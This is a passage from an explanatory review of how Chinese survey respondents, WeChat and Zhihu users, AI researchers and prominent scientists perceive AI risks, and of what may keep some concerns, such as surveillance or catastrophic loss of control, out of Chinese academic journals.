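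Trust may also affect how much people worry about AI. *How can social trust systems reduce the public's AI risk perception?* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2025) used a 2023 online survey and found that people who trusted scientists and the government saw less risk in AI, while those who trusted engineers and friends and relatives saw more. The link was stronger for scientists than for the government. If trust in scientists does reassure people, a warning from a famous scientist could make them worry more, though the survey did not test this.

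It is harder to tell whether the public has become more worried. A 2022 poll by the research company Ipsos, cited by Corvino and Li, found that 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, the highest share of any country polled. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?*, published by the state news agency Xinhua in September 2026, gave a figure of 69%. It did not name its survey, so the apparent decline may come from differences in the people polled and the questions asked.

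### WeChat and Zhihu

Social media posts show what people write about without being given a list of dangers. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) analyses 395 articles from WeChat's public accounts and 372 posts from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, dated from 2014 to 2020. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found them by searching both platforms for "AI ethics" and "AI morality".

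Researchers wrote 47% of the WeChat articles, while media outlets and the technology industry each contributed about 18%. On Zhihu, members of the general public wrote 65% of the posts. The two groups worried about different things:

| Concern | Share on WeChat | Share on Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and liability | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| The future of humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% |
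| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Algorithms that nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |

The figure for the future of humanity on Zhihu is probably a misprint. The Zhihu column adds up to only 54%, while the WeChat column adds up to 91%, which leaves room for a ninth category. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also describe jobs as the second most common concern on Zhihu and say that its users emphasised the future of humanity. The true figure is probably well above 11.7%, which would make the future of humanity the leading concern on the site.

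Ordinary Chinese internet users may have been discussing whether AI could overtake humanity years before ChatGPT, when the subject was missing from the leading keywords of journal articles. The evidence comes from Zhihu posts in a category that also includes fears that AI will isolate people or take the human touch out of medicine and teaching. Many of the posts drew on American science fiction, and Zhihu's users are disproportionately technology workers and students.

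The WeChat articles look more like the journal articles, partly because academics wrote many of them. The examples of biased AI in the WeChat articles came mostly from abroad, as did the scandals in the articles Zhu read.

Both platforms are subject to censorship, and the government also uses paid commentators to steer discussion. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite earlier research which found that social media posts on AI in general largely followed the state media's emphasis on economic benefits. Their own sample was more critical, perhaps because they searched for posts about ethics. Of the Zhihu posts in the sample, 39% stressed AI's risks and 19% stressed its benefits.

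### AI researchers and prominent scientists

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover only AI experts in China. The closest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a worldwide survey that received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. Of those who gave a country of work, 8%, or about 300 people, named China. The survey was in English and went to people who had written English-language papers, so it missed experts who publish only in Chinese.

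O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers worldwide, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers.

Researchers sound far more worried when asked other questions. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. The surveys had different respondents, but their results are compatible, because a researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

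Several eminent Chinese scientists have issued grave warnings about AI, although The New York Times ran the headline *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* in March 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zeng Yi telling the UN Security Council that there is a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. Zeng also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

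*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026) examines three others. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 that machines could surpass the human brain, and was mostly hopeful about it. He signed the pause letter too, but said in 2025 that the right response was to build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. Even so, the academy has produced little safety research.

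Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, a principle he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the 45-degree line on a graph of the two. His lab backs this position with a great deal of safety research.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was referring to the unreliability of neural networks, and he considered deepfake fraud a present danger. But he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. Zhang is chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the danger.

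Like the comparison of prominent Americans and Chinese, such statements cannot show how common the fear is. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is also selective, covering three of the scientists who speak most about safety.

It also warns that public figures generally avoid contradicting the party and sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote. Scholars have more freedom while the leadership is undecided.

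### What keeps ideas out of the journals

Some concerns are more common in the surveys and statements than in journals. There is much better evidence for some of the several possible reasons than for others.

| Source of bias | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Political sensitivity | Censors removed an article by the law professor Lao Dongyan | Authors avoid Chinese scandals and the term "human rights" for political reasons |
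| Editors | Journals publish few articles on government surveillance | Editors reject such articles |
| Careers | Universities have required doctoral students to publish in listed journals | Scholars choose dangers that officials emphasise |
| Database coverage | CNKI announced limits on foreign access in 2023, and OpenAlex covers few recent Chinese articles | Foreign studies miss some dangers more than others |

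The evidence about editors is the weakest. Nobody seems to have published figures on which AI articles Chinese journals reject, so it is impossible to distinguish rejection by editors from self-censorship by researchers.

Political pressure probably affects discussion of some dangers more than others. Students ranked surveillance first among AI's risks, yet the scholars Zhu studied wrote very little about government surveillance. The survey's wording also covered loss of privacy to companies, which may explain part of the gap, and self-censorship is a plausible explanation for the rest. Job losses may be sensitive too. Corvino and Li cite research by Gary King and colleagues, who found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action. By that logic, a call for taxi drivers to resist driverless cars would be riskier to publish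 than an essay on superintelligence.

Catastrophic AI risk is unlikely to be a forbidden subject in China. A state research institute was publishing on it in 2020, and *People's Daily* and *Qiushi* have since published warnings about it. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI. Some conclusions may still be unwelcome, such as that China should stop developing advanced AI, because the government relies on the technology for economic growth.

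Official approval can also inflate the literature. Now that Xi and the official frameworks mention loss of control, ambitious scholars have a reason to write about it. A surge of articles in 2027 could reflect the same career incentives that encourage articles on ideology, even if scholars had not become more worried.

There is no obvious reason why CNKI's limits on foreign access would hide articles on catastrophe more than articles on education. Gaps in what CNKI collects may matter more, because a search of journals will miss Zeng's address to the UN, Zhou's speeches and many scholars' WeChat essays.

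### Silence and lack of concern

The small number of articles on catastrophic risk probably reflects low priority more than hidden fear. Students surveyed outside the journal system also gave extinction a low probability. Few researchers worldwide name extinction as their main worry, so its rarity in Chinese journals is not especially surprising.

But a keyword count cannot distinguish low priority from indifference. Suppose that 40 of 100 scholars see a serious chance of catastrophe, but only three consider it the most pressing problem. If each of the 100 writes one article about the problem they consider most pressing, three articles will concern catastrophe, the same number as if the other 37 worried scholars had never considered it.

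Some people may also take the danger seriously but expect the state to handle it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. Someone who trusts such measures has less reason to write about extinction, but the measures would work only if the state noticed the problem in time and could still switch the system off.

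An anonymous survey could distinguish between these possibilities by asking authors how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they expect the government to prevent one, and whether they have ever dropped the subject from an article. Comparing their answers with their published work would show how much of their concern is missing from the journals.
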